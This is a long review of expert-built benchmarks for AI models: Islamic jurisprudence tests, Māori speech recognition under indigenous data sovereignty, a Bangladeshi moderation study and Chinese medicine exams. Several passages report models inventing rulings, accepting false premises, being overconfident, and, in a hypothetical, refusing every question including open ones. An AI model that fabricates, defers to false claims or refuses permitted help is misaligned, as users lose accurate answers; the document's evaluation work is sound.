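The funeral question is one of 120 in FiqhQA, a benchmark by Atif and colleagues. The questions cover worship, almsgiving, pilgrimage, marriage and divorce. For each question, the researchers recorded the answer of each of the four Sunni schools in Arabic and English, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs. They took the rulings from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, a standard reference work, and used GPT-4o to turn them into questions and answers. Native Arabic speakers then checked the results.

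In English, GPT-4o was also the best of the six models tested, with 46% of its answers fully correct and 17% completely wrong. Aya Expanse was the worst, with 15% fully correct. In Arabic, GPT-4o tied for first with Fanar, a model from Qatar, at 28% fully correct, and Gemma 2 came last at 6%. Every model did worse in Arabic, even though the encyclopedia is in Arabic. These models are now old, so the differences between languages and schools matter more than the scores themselves.

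In English, GPT-4o got 56% of answers fully correct for the Hanafi school, 49% for the Hanbali, 41% for the Shafi'i and 37% for the Maliki. Atif and colleagues suspect that the web has more Hanafi material. But they also say they know the Hanafi school best and corrected several errors in its entries. The Hanafi answer key may therefore be more accurate than the Maliki one, so models may more often get credit for correct Hanafi answers. Differences in the keys' accuracy cannot explain the whole gap, since Fanar did best on Shafi'i questions. A Maliki scholar could find out how much they explain by rechecking 120 answers.

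Atif and colleagues also tested whether models would decline to answer when unsure. Jurists have long respected this, and they have a proverb that admitting ignorance is half of knowledge. On a tenth of the questions, the researchers told each model to reply "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt, or it would go to jail. In a stricter version, they added that a mistake would also send the user to prison. They counted "I don't know" replies separately from right and wrong answers.

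With the milder warning, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the Arabic questions and got almost none wrong, but it answered only about 9% correctly. GPT-4o declined none of the English questions and got about 45% wrong. Fanar declined a quarter of the English questions with the milder warning but only 4% with the stricter one, which suggests that its refusals had little to do with whether it could answer correctly. Jurists should decide how to weigh withheld correct answers against avoided errors in a single score, just as they should set the penalties in a rubric. They might be stricter about the validity of a divorce than about a recommended prayer.

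GPT-4o did most of the grading by comparing each answer with the key. To check its grades, two people per language also graded a sample, 96 answers in all. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. By convention, an alpha of 0.8 is reliable and 0.667 is the minimum for tentative conclusions. The human graders' agreement with each other was 0.82 in English and 0.69 in Arabic, and GPT-4o's average agreement with them was 0.77 and 0.68. Both Arabic figures are just above the minimum. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the other model tested as a grader, reached only 0.46 in Arabic.

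Some of the disagreement may come from vocabulary. Hanafi jurists use *wajib* for a duty one grade below *fard*, the strictest kind, while other schools generally treat the two words as equivalent. The grading instructions did not cover this difference.

### Invented rulings and misattributed opinions

A model that confuses two schools still reports a view that some jurist has held. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also invent rulings that no jurist ever gave or credit real opinions to the wrong person. An associate professor of Islamic law read 38 legal texts, written over about 1,200 years, from the four main Sunni schools, the small Zahiri school and two Shia schools, the Twelver and the Zaydi. The professor wrote 271 questions with answers, on subjects such as contracts, family law and crime, and then supervised their expansion into 718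 test questions.

The researchers put these to nine models available in 2025, without web search. GPT-5 did best with 67.65% correct and Llama 3.1 8B did worst with 30.96%, in both cases with sample answers in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate, 19%, and GPT-OSS-120B the highest, 59%. GPT-5's was 21%.

The hallucination rates overstate how often models invent rulings, because the scoring rules count every wrong answer as a hallucination, along with partly correct answers that contain something made up. Wrong answers account for about 14 percentage points of GPT-5's 21% hallucination rate.

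The overall scores also need care because they give equal weight to 13 tasks of very different sizes. One task has 267 questions about whether a named book covers a certain topic. Nearly all the correct answers appear to be "yes", since the professor had found the topics in those books, and even Llama 3.1 8B scored 98%. The task on comparing schools has only five questions, so each is worth about 1.5 percentage points of the overall score, while GPT-5 leads Claude by 2 points. Five questions are also far too few to show how well a model handles differences between schools.

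Models had the most trouble reproducing a text exactly. GPT-5 did better than any other model on questions about whether an author cites other jurists on a point, and which ones, answering 47% correctly. It explained the reasoning behind a rule correctly 78% of the time. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that models discuss legal principles fluently but invent plausible material when they don't know the texts. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since a list of six conditions offers more ways to lose a mark than a general explanation.

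Their main example of fabrication also shows how hard it can be to prove. It concerns the *salam* contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods delivered later. The researchers asked which conditions Abu Hanifa, founder of the Hanafi school, set for this contract according to a manual by the eleventh-century jurist al-Quduri. Their answer key lists six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost marks for fabrication because it included two conditions that are not on the list, the availability of the goods and the place of delivery.

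But the standard text of al-Quduri's manual attributes seven conditions to Abu Hanifa, and the seventh is the place of delivery, for goods that are costly to transport. The manual also requires the goods to be available from the date of the contract until delivery falls due. Claude's answer had other gaps, but the two requirements it supposedly invented appear to be sound Hanafi law. The researchers did not measure the professor's agreement with a second reader because, they said, the answers came directly from authoritative books. A second Hanafi scholar would probably have noticed the missing condition.

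Two other experts in Islamic law graded a sample of 140 replies to the harder questions without seeing each other's grades, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.73. OpenAI's o3, the model judge that graded every reply, had a kappa of 0.78 with one expert and 0.84 with the other. Because all three graded against the same answer key, this agreement is good evidence that o3 applied the key as the experts would, but not that the key is right.

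The 51 trick questions, each containing a false statement, gave clearer results. One described a famous Hanafi work as a major Maliki one and asked what was typically Maliki about it. Another gave the number of male witnesses required for a marriage as four instead of two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the false statement 8% of the time, GPT-5 18% and GPT-OSS-120B 86%. A user who has misremembered a rule could easily ask such a question, and a scholar would correct the mistake before answering. The models also rarely admitted ignorance, and none declined more than 4% of the questions overall.

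### Professors take the test

In *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) had scholars check the questions much more thoroughly. Their IslamicTurathBench has 3,465 questions in Arabic, based on 35 books from seven fields of Islamic scholarship, including fiqh. Three professors of Islamic studies chose the books. A researcher with a master's degree selected passages, had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft questions from them, discarded the bad drafts and edited the rest. The professors then reviewed the questions in their own fields.

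After a trial run, the experts re-examined 462 questions that had produced suspicious results and corrected 112 of them, about a quarter. In 12 cases the multiple-choice key had marked the wrong option. Professors had already approved the questions, so answer keys with less review probably contain a fair number of errors.

The researchers tested ten systems between December 11, 2025 and March 3, 2026. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 0.889 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.826. ALLaM-2-7B, a small Saudi model, came last with 0.543. Two systems built for Islamic questions scored about 0.75. The researchers had used Gemini models to help write the questions and grade the open answers, which may have given Gemini 3 Pro an advantage. But it also led by nine points on multiple-choice questions, which don't need a model to grade them.

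Gaben and colleagues found that the ten systems averaged 0.84 when given the relevant passage and 0.57 when they had to write an answer from memory, which is how most people use a chatbot. The systems were also overconfident. On the questions answered from memory, GPT-5.1's average confidence was about 25 points higher than its average grade. The study did not count invented rulings.

Three professors took part of the test without looking anything up. They scored 0.754 on 148 questions, against 0.900 for Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage because they had to answer questions from all seven fields, not only their own. They scored lower with the passage in front of them (0.632) than from memory (0.748). Having the passage presumably did not hurt their understanding, but they may have written short answers that left out details in the reference answer, which a chatbot's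 longer reply would include. On the 42 questions from memory, Gemini 3 Pro led by only 0.771 to 0.748, which is close to a tie with so few questions.

The professors dealt with legitimate disagreement by tying a question to a named book, author or school wherever scholars differ, and by accepting several answers to 32 of the open questions. But the six fiqh books are all by Shafi'i authors, so a high score in fiqh mainly shows knowledge of Shafi'i law. Gaben and colleagues do not claim to cover every school. One of their sample questions, about when a fasting person must break the fast, names no school. If the schools disagree on any question like this, only the Shafi'i answer is marked correct, with the same result as in the funeral example.

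### Is the chatbot good company?

*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tests how AI models behave, not what they know. Its standard is a hadith that compares a good companion to a perfume seller, whose visitors leave with a pleasant scent, and a bad one to a man working a blacksmith's bellows, who may burn their clothes.

The 140 scenarios are based on *Riyad al-Salihin*, a thirteenth-century collection of Qur'anic verses and hadith about virtues and vices. Muslims of different schools read it. Most of the scenarios describe problems anyone could have. In one, the user wants help writing a message to expose a coworker who takes credit for the user's work. After the model's first reply, the user pushes back, for example with flattery, an emotional appeal or a misquoted ruling. Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then grade the tested model's advice on a five-step scale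 from −1 to +1, using verses and hadith from the relevant chapter.

When the user had not declared a faith, Ansari, an Islamic assistant built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored +0.48 after the pushback. GPT-5.5 scored +0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.23. The other five systems scored below zero, with Qwen3 235B last at −0.48. GPT-5.5 rose to +0.73 when the prompt described the user as a practising Muslim. A few words of context also made a large difference on the Christian ethics questions. A one-page guide to good companionship raised GPT-5.5's score further, to +0.87, but the guide describes much of what the judges reward, so part of this last gain may come from giving the model the grading criteria.

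The judges gave exactly the same grade 66% of the time. No scholars have formally reviewed the scenarios, the choice of texts or the grades, and Kadous and Olsen write that scholars must do so before anyone draws normative conclusions from the scores. One of their cases shows why. A user wants to reconcile two estranged siblings by telling each of them affectionate things the other never said. Ansari cited a hadith that permits untruths to make peace between people, praised the plan and wrote the messages. It received the lowest grade, and Kadous and Olsen say it misapplied a genuine text.

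A qualified scholar might well agree with Ansari. Classical jurists discussed this concession with a similar go-between in mind, and *Riyad al-Salihin* has a chapter on permissible falsehoods. Kadous and Olsen designed the benchmark so that judges would rely on the source texts, not their own views of Islamic law, but here the grade seems to depend on a disputed reading of the law.

### Rulings in books and rulings for a person

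Scholars did very different amounts of work on the four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the questions | Who checked them | Who graded the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiqhQA (Atif and colleagues) | GPT-4o, from an encyclopedia; an expert advised on what to include | Native Arabic speakers and the researchers | GPT-4o; people with no stated religious training checked 96 answers |
| IslamicLegalBench (Elmahjub and colleagues) | A professor of Islamic law | The same professor | o3; two experts in Islamic law checked 140 answers |
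| IslamicTurathBench (Gaben and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro and a researcher with a master's degree | Three professors | Model judges, chosen after an expert review of 20 questions |
| JaleesBench (Kadous and Olsen) | The researchers, with a model's help in sorting the chapters | No scholars so far | Two model judges |

All four take their standard from books, so anyone can check the answer key against the source, as the *salam* question shows. A model that cannot report a school's ruling is unlikely to apply it well, so a low score is a good reason not to trust it with questions of religious law. A high score is weaker evidence that a model can be trusted, because jurists do more than report what books contain.

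Atif and colleagues distinguish between a ruling, which is a school's established position, and a fatwa, which is a jurist's answer to a particular question in its context. They tested only rulings. A mufti, a jurist who issues fatwas, would probably ask the woman with diabetes what her doctor advises, whether fasting has made her ill before and whether she could make up the missed fasts in winter, when the days are shorter. Her answers determine which rule applies. None of the benchmarks lets a model ask such questions and use the answers. Three consist of single questions, and in JaleesBench the user's second message is the same whatever the model's reply.

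A model graded against a written answer key can lose marks for answering as a mufti would. In FiqhQA, an answer that added relevant information beyond the reference answer could be graded partly correct instead of fully correct, although Atif and colleagues note that muftis often add such information.

Books also record disagreements that a school's jurists have to resolve in practice. One question in IslamicLegalBench concerns contracts to manufacture goods, which Abu Hanifa allowed only under specific conditions, while his students Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani allowed them more broadly. All three are Hanafi authorities, so someone who asks for the Hanafi position still needs a living jurist to say which opinion to follow. If two muftis disagreed, averaging their grades for a model's answer could reward a compromise that neither accepts.

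Many religious authorities would object to an AI mufti however well it scored. Elmahjub and colleagues report that the council of Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Indonesian Muslim organisation, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas because they lack a mufti's wisdom and intuition. The classical jurist Ibn 'Abd al-Barr required a mufti to have moral integrity and a commitment to justice. These conditions concern who may issue a fatwa, and a model could answer every benchmark question correctly without meeting them.

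Other scholars accept AI as a supervised research aid. Malaysian scholars recommend that a system state which school it follows or present answers from several sources. Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot gives only fatwas that scholars have already verified and connects users to a scholar for anything else. The most important task for such a system is to identify which questions need a jurist. Muftis could test it with real questions from their own files, including some that look routine until the mufti asks about the person's circumstances.

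## Indigenous knowledge holders and control over the test

The Islamic benchmarks take their answer keys from published books, so they disclose only what is already public. Indigenous communities pass on much of their knowledge by speech and practice, and they restrict when or with whom some of it may be shared. Navajo families traditionally tell Coyote stories only in winter. Many Aboriginal Australian communities keep some ceremonies for initiated men and others for women, and among peoples of the Pacific Northwest a song can belong to one family. Anyone building a benchmark on such knowledge would have to write down the correct answers, and a person entitled to know an answer may not be entitled to give it to strangers. Knowledge holders therefore often have to decide whether a test should exist at all before deciding how to build it.

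If researchers publish 200 questions and answers about a people's ceremonies, anyone can read them, regardless of family, gender or time of year. A developer that collects text from the web may add them to its training data, and its model can then repeat the answers to any user, even if the researchers only wanted to test whether models could already answer the questions.

Such a disclosure is very hard to undo. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori, the Māori language. That is only 0.2% of the total, but more than three times what Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station, had gathered from volunteers to train its first model. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues objected on the station's behalf in *OpenAI's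 Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023). Willison quotes their main questions in *8th February 2023* (2023), including who gave the developers access to indigenous data and who gave them the right to release something derived from it. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* that every version of Whisper be retrained without Māori, though this would not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

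### The CARE principles applied to a benchmark

The objection rests on data sovereignty, a people's right to decide how others collect, hold and use knowledge and data about them. According to *IKTRACE* (2026), the Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 to put this right into practice. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) sets them out for researchers. The CARE principles complement the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* criticizes FAIR for encouraging data sharing while ignoring history and differences in power.

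The definitions below follow the University of Cambridge's *CARE principles*. The last column applies each principle to a step in building an imagined benchmark on a people's traditional stories.

| Principle | Requirement | Step | What it could mean for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples benefit from the data | Writing the questions | The questions serve a purpose the community chose, such as deciding whether its schools should use a chatbot |
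| Authority to control | Others respect indigenous peoples' authority over their data | Fixing the answer key | Storytellers decide which answers to write down, who keeps them and when to destroy them |
| Responsibility | People who work with the data show how its use supports self-determination and collective benefit | Reporting the score | Researchers report to the community first and account for every use of the questions |
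| Ethics | Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage | Grading the answers | A grader can refuse to read or mark a model's invented version of a sacred story |

Communities often do the work without having control over it. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) describes research institutions that ask speakers of smaller languages for intensive labelling but give them little recognition, money or say over the resulting models. A benchmark project could employ fifty elders as graders and still fail to meet the first two principles.

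CARE is less helpful on who may give permission. A tribal council might agree to publish a story that belongs to one family, or male elders might approve questions about women's knowledge. The researchers could then have a signed agreement but still disclose knowledge without the consent of the people responsible for it.

### Te Hiku Media's own speech benchmark

Te Hiku Media belongs to five iwi, or tribes, in the far north of New Zealand. It wanted a speech recognition model to transcribe the decades of interviews in its archive with elders who grew up speaking Māori. To test such a model, it first considered FLEURS, a public set of recordings in 102 languages. The Māori part consists of Wikipedia sentences that translators put into Māori and speakers read aloud.

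In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and their colleagues at Te Hiku assessed FLEURS and the text collection behind it as they would assess a student's Māori. They found beginners' grammar, misplaced macrons (the marks over long vowels) and a description of heavy traffic that used the word for physical or emotional weight. Māori people appeared in only four passages, all about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. FLEURS had four Māori speakers, two of whom had poor pronunciation.

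These faults affect scores as well as dignity. Speech recognition benchmarks usually report a word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

In one FLEURS recording that Duncan and colleagues quote, the speaker misreads 5 of the 15 words, including *hiahia* ("want"), which becomes *haehae* ("slash"). FLEURS treats the written sentence as correct, so a model that transcribed the speech exactly would have an error rate of 33% (5/15) on this recording and could do worse than one that guessed what the speaker should have said.

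Te Hiku's benchmark, Te Taumata, contains about ten and a half hours of speech from 37 people. Language specialists at the station chose the recordings and wrote the transcription rules, and a senior specialist reviewed each transcript. The most important part, Native Sound, has four speakers born before 1930 who learned Māori in homes with little English. Other parts cover younger first-language speakers, second-language learners, New Zealand English and conversations that switch between the two languages.

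The first version of Te Hiku's model had an error rate of 27% on this benchmark, and a later version had an error rate of 10%. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* gives the model's accuracy as 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech. NVIDIA supplied the chips and software. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* gives FLEURS figures for general systems, including the company's own Scribe.

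| Model | Benchmark | Word error rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku, first version | Te Taumata | 27% | Duncan and colleagues |
| Te Hiku, later version | Te Taumata | 10% | Duncan and colleagues |
| Scribe v1 | FLEURS | 15.6% | ElevenLabs |
| Whisper Large v3 | FLEURS | 36.5% | ElevenLabs |
| Gemini Flash 2 | FLEURS | 42.3% | ElevenLabs |

The table does not show that Te Hiku's model beats the others, because the two benchmarks contain very different speech. Duncan and colleagues report that their model got progressively worse on FLEURS as it improved on Native Sound. They attribute this to the lack of native speakers in FLEURS, and its faulty transcripts may also have contributed. They also ran Whisper and a model from Meta on Te Taumata, which is the fairer comparison. Citing *Time* magazine, Cleary (2024) reports in *Future-proofing te reo with data science* that Te Hiku's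 system outperforms those of major technology companies. It has 120 million parameters, compared with Whisper's 1,550 million. These comparisons are at least two years old, and the general systems of late 2026 may be much better.

*Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) suggests that bilingual speech is still a problem for Whisper. It tested several versions on recordings that mixed English with Cantonese, Taishanese and Māori, and some did poorly at both detecting and transcribing the non-English passages. This was a small pilot and gives no separate error rate for Māori, so it supports Te Hiku's decision to test bilingual speech more than it supports any ranking.

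### A better score that the specialists rejected

Te Hiku's language specialists can stop the release of a model. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where they did. Engineers had fixed a fault that made the model lose text when a new speaker began, and the word error rate improved. But when the specialists read the transcripts, they noticed that the new model no longer handled the northern dialect.

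Native speakers in the far north often pronounce *wh* as *h*. They say *hakamua* for *whakamua*, "forward", but still spell it with *wh*. Earlier versions of the model got this right, but the new one sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which combines the words for "dance" and "front" and makes no sense. The specialists thought this misrepresented the community that owned the model and held back the release. They were willing to accept another new fault, confusing *ko* and *kua* at the start of a sentence, because either word could be grammatical there.

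The word error rate does not capture this distinction, because it counts *ko* for *kua* as one error and *haka mua* for *whakamua* as two, however much either matters to a listener. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had weakened the link between the *h* sound and the *wh* spelling. It added about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori and more than 500 hours of synthetic bilingual speech, which solved the problem and lowered the error rate further. This is strong evidence that a community's judgment changed a model, but Te Hiku's engineers and graders worked for the same organisation, an advantage few communities share.

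Te Hiku's choices also disadvantage some Māori speakers. Improving the model's score on Native Sound made it slightly worse for younger first-language speakers and for bilingual speech. Duncan and colleagues considered the loss acceptable because restoring the older sound was the community's priority, but second-language learners and younger speakers are the people most likely to use the software. Native Sound also uses only four voices, the same number that Duncan and colleagues criticise in FLEURS, and it favours the northern dialect. Another iwi could reasonably prefer different recordings and a different trade-off.

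### The licence

Te Hiku Media releases its tools under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. Under the terms for its transcription service, anyone who submits a recording remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. Users may not build their own Māori datasets or models with the tool. In the licence for its speech software, Te Hiku argues that simply opening access to its tools, data and knowledge would allow further digital colonisation. It calls this a living licence and expects to revise it.

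*IKTRACE* reports that the station has backed this up by turning down corporate offers for its recordings. A New Zealand government team also asked the station for permission to use the licence for cultural material, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. But a licence mainly binds people willing to read and follow it. It gives Te Hiku grounds to complain about misuse, while keeping a recording off the web prevents a developer from copying it.

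### Who decided in other projects

Kingsley Eng, a master's student at the University of Waikato, used less than eight hours of recordings to build a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. His supervisor, Te Taka Keegan, belongs to that community. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that 68 fluent speakers and a professional evaluator judged the result. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026) says that the team tuned the pronunciation to what Keegan calls the "Māori ear". Google provided unrestricted funding and claimed no ownership. The university team had authority over the project, and Keegan linked it to the dialect's speakers. Other iwi can adapt the design for their own dialects.

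An earlier Waikato report, *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, comes closer to testing a chatbot's knowledge. The team ran small open models on its own campus and asked them questions in Māori and English. One version of Llama 2 attributed the Treaty of Waitangi to the governments of India and Asia, though Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed it in 1840. Others answered in English or repeated a word until they ran out of space. These models are far behind current ones, so their failures are weak evidence of how a chatbot would perform today. But the report contains an unfinished note asking Keegan what one model's answers were like. Apparently, whoever ran that model could not grade the answers and had to wait for Keegan, one of the few people who could.

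Two projects in Hawaiʻi gave educators a role. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes tools for auditing AI that researchers designed with local educators, so the educators at best shared authority. Known AI faults include mistranslating *moʻolelo* (stories) and omitting the *ʻokina*, a Hawaiian consonant written with a mark like an apostrophe. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025) concerns tests of pupils in Hawaiian-language schools, not tests of models, but it shows how a community institution can set conditions for researchers, who worked under the assessment programme's own AI policy. That policy prioritises cultural sovereignty, care of data and human expertise.

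These examples all come from New Zealand and Hawaiʻi, where universities, broadcasters and schools already work in the indigenous language. Most concern how a language sounds or looks, and only the Waikato trials tested general models on factual questions. The examples therefore provide little evidence about how a people without such institutions could test a chatbot's answers about their law or ceremonies.

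### Two experts in Bangladesh

In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could explain why a social media post might hurt a minority in Bangladesh. They worked with 11 Hindus, from the country's largest religious minority, and 11 Chakma, from its largest indigenous people. Over a month in private Facebook and WhatsApp groups, the participants shared posts they found insensitive and explained why. The collection contains 132 examples, 53 about Hindus and 79 about Chakma.

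GPT-4 then commented on the posts twice, first unaided. The second time, software searched the community's collection for relevant explanations and added them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Two experts, one from each community, reviewed the responses to ten randomly chosen posts. The Hindu expert held a qualification in Sanskrit learning and moderated online groups, and the other had represented indigenous people's rights internationally.

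The indigenous expert found the community's explanations especially useful for one post, which told people who wanted the army out of the hills that they did not know what they were talking about. Without the explanations, GPT-4 described the post as not hurtful or culturally insensitive. With them, it described the post as dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording. Both versions missed a sexual obscenity aimed at indigenous women in another post.

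The Hindu expert found most answers somewhat correct, but considered GPT-4's shallow without the added material. In response to a post saying that Hindus should not worship idols, the version with that material explained how some Hindus use idols to express devotion. It also cited a verse that the expert considered accurate but too literally translated, since Hindu traditions interpret it differently and a few reject idols altogether. Das and colleagues warn that prescribing a "singular viewpoint" can be insensitive to the diversity of Hindu practice, particularly when an outsider does it.

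That warning also applies to the collection. Most of the Hindu contributors came from underprivileged castes, which Das and colleagues valued as a counterweight to Brahmin interpretations. A Brahmin priest might object to some of the explanations, and 11 contributors cannot speak for all Hindus in Bangladesh. None of the eight researchers was Chakma. The researchers designed the prompts and ran the evaluation, so the communities did not control the test, although they supplied the standard it used.

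The results probably overstate how much the method would help with new posts. The test posts came from the same collection that the software searched, so GPT-4 could receive the community's explanation of the post it was assessing. The collection also contained only posts that somebody had found insensitive, so a model that flagged every post would have appeared to perform well. Testing on unseen posts, including harmless ones, would address both problems. Das and colleagues acknowledge that an assessment by two experts is subjective.

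One advantage of Mod-Guide for data sovereignty is that its explanations stay in a separate collection, so the researchers can correct or remove individual explanations at the community's request. Training a model on them would mix them irreversibly into its parameters. But Mod-Guide still sends each explanation it retrieves to GPT-4, which OpenAI runs, so the method would be unsuitable for knowledge that must not leave the community.

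### Testing without publishing the answers

The simplest way to limit disclosure is to test only what is already public. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) explains that when New Zealand's public broadcaster agreed to share Māori recordings with Te Hiku, it included only material that had already aired and carried no restrictions. The broadcaster also ruled out profit and any reuse beyond the agreement. A benchmark built this way can show whether a model knows what outsiders are allowed to know, but not how it handles other knowledge.

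A private test set, like Te Taumata, can cover more than a public one because the community keeps the questions and answer key and publishes only the scores. The community can test an open model on its own computers, as the Waikato team did. Testing a model that runs only on a company's servers means sending the company every question, and a question such as "Which plant do the women burn on the second night?" reveals a good deal even without the answer. For sensitive subjects, a community may have to choose between protecting its questions and testing the models that most people use.

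Knowledge holders can also grade answers without writing an answer key. The 68 people who judged the Waikato-Maniapoto voice only had to listen. An elder could read a chatbot's account of a ceremony and record a pass or a fail. The Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template* could supply terms for such a session. The template was written for maps and other local data. It keeps Māori knowledge as the exclusive property of the people it comes from and restricts outsiders from using or retaining it. Even under those terms, nobody should publish a restricted answer together with its grade, because a pass confirms that the answer is right. Without a key, however, the elders must grade the answers again for each new model.

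The fourth design gives a model credit for declining to answer. The answer key needs to record only that a subject is restricted, and a good reply might tell the user to ask the community's elders. This differs from the test in which models could answer "I don't know" to questions of Islamic law, because here a model should decline even if it knows the answer.

Such a test also needs questions on open subjects. Suppose it has 50 restricted questions and 50 open ones. Model A declines 45 of the restricted questions and answers 40 of the open ones correctly, while Model B declines all 100. Model B scores higher on the restricted questions, 100% to 90%, but it would refuse to help a child with a Māori greeting. A separate score for the open questions, 80% for Model A and 0% for Model B, shows this problem. The list of restricted subjects may itself be sensitive, so the community might have to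 keep it private. Some questions also have no single correct response. A story that may be told only in winter might call for an answer in January and a refusal in July, and other rules depend on a user's clan or initiation, which a chatbot cannot verify. None of the projects above scored refusals in this way, so it is uncertain how well it would work in practice.

### Can outsiders trust a closed test?

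Outsiders cannot check a score on questions they are not allowed to see. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) supports much of what indigenous communities ask for, including recognition of oral knowledge and a role in setting the criteria. But it also calls for evaluators to disclose all their design choices, from topic selection to the graders' demographics, so that others can audit the cultural assumptions behind them. Te Hiku has a conflict of interest because it tests its own model on its own private benchmark, much as Gloo does with its Christian one. Openness has also helped expose mistakes. Te Hiku's staff could find the misread sentence in FLEURS only because FLEURS is public.

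Duncan and colleagues reply that they built the benchmark mainly for their own language community and withhold it to protect that community's sovereignty. But they describe how they chose the speakers, the speakers' age groups, the hours of speech, the transcription process and the benchmark's regional bias. They release no recordings that developers could train on, yet their description covers most of what *Whose Facts Count?* asks for.

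This reply is convincing when the community uses the score to make its own decisions. Te Hiku does not need outside approval to hold back a model that garbles its dialect, and its listeners will notice if the transcripts are bad. The reply is weaker when Te Hiku uses the score to support a public claim, such as that it outperforms the largest technology companies, because readers have to take the station's word for it. Te Hiku already shares tools and benchmarks with others who work on Māori speech recognition. It could let another iwi's language specialists run the competing models on Te Taumata under its licence and publish the error rates, while the recordings stay in Kaitāia.

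## Traditional medicine practitioners

Traditional medicine practitioners judge a prescription by how faithfully it follows their tradition's texts and practice, while doctors and pharmacists judge it by clinical evidence that it benefits the patient. By contrast, Te Hiku's specialists could hold back a model for garbling the northern dialect because no outside profession has a competing standard for good Māori.

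Suppose a man takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks a chatbot how an old injury is treated in Chinese medicine. He has a stabbing pain in one spot and a purplish tongue. In Chinese medicine, these are typical signs of blood stasis, and danshen, the root of red sage, is a standard herb for it. But danshen can strengthen warfarin's effect, and doctors have reported dangerous bleeding in patients who took both.

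| Reply | Fidelity | Benefit to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Names blood stasis and prescribes a formula with danshen | Pass | Fail |
| Tells him to take no herbs with warfarin and says nothing about Chinese medicine | Fail | Pass |
| Explains blood stasis and its usual herbs, and warns him not to take danshen with warfarin | Pass | Pass |

Averaging the two grades would give both the danshen prescription and the flat refusal 50%, although only the prescription could put the man in hospital.

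### How a practitioner reaches a pattern

Practitioners of Chinese medicine choose a treatment by pattern diagnosis, which assigns the patient to a traditional category. *Visual Agreement Analyses of Traditional Chinese Medicine* describes the four examinations that begin the process: inspection, listening and smelling, questioning, and touch, which includes feeling the pulse. If a woman sleeps badly, for example, the practitioner might see a pale tongue, hear a weak voice, learn that she is tired and forgetful and has little appetite, and feel a thin, weak pulse.

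The practitioner then sorts these findings by the Eight Principles, which are four pairs of opposites. The pairs are yin and yang, interior and exterior, cold and heat, and deficiency and excess. The patient's signs suggest an interior deficiency. The practitioner next works out which organ systems it affects. These systems are groups of functions and do not match the anatomical organs. Poor appetite suggests the spleen, and sleeplessness and forgetfulness suggest the heart, so the patient's pattern is a deficiency of both. The treatment principle for this pattern is to strengthen the heart and spleen. The practitioner picks a classical formula that does this and adjusts its herbs and doses to suit the patient.

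Another patient with insomnia might have a red tongue, night sweats and a thin, rapid pulse, which would suggest yin deficiency and call for a different formula. A grader therefore needs to know the pattern to mark a prescription for insomnia, and a mistake about the pattern usually makes the later steps wrong too. A chatbot also cannot feel a pulse. In a written test, someone has already examined the patient and judged the pulse to be thin, so the test leaves out one of the hardest parts of the job.

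### Questions from licensing examinations

Licensing examinations give benchmark developers thousands of questions with official answers. According to *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), no model tested on TCMBench, an early benchmark of this kind, reached the 60% pass mark, including GPT-4. Models soon did much better. *MTCMB* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, answered 94% of 4,800 practitioner examination questions correctly. Certified practitioners helped assemble and review the MTCMB benchmark.

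In *TCM-Ladder* (2025), Xie, Yu and colleagues collected 52,169 questions, some of which involve identifying herbs or tongue features from photographs. Licensed practitioners wrote 5,000 of the questions, and two other physicians checked each of those. Much of the rest came from examinations and websites. Two physicians who had not worked on the dataset answered part of the test and scored 64%, about four points below the best model, Bencao. But Bencao is the research team's own model and, unlike the outside models, could draw on the part of the dataset reserved for training.

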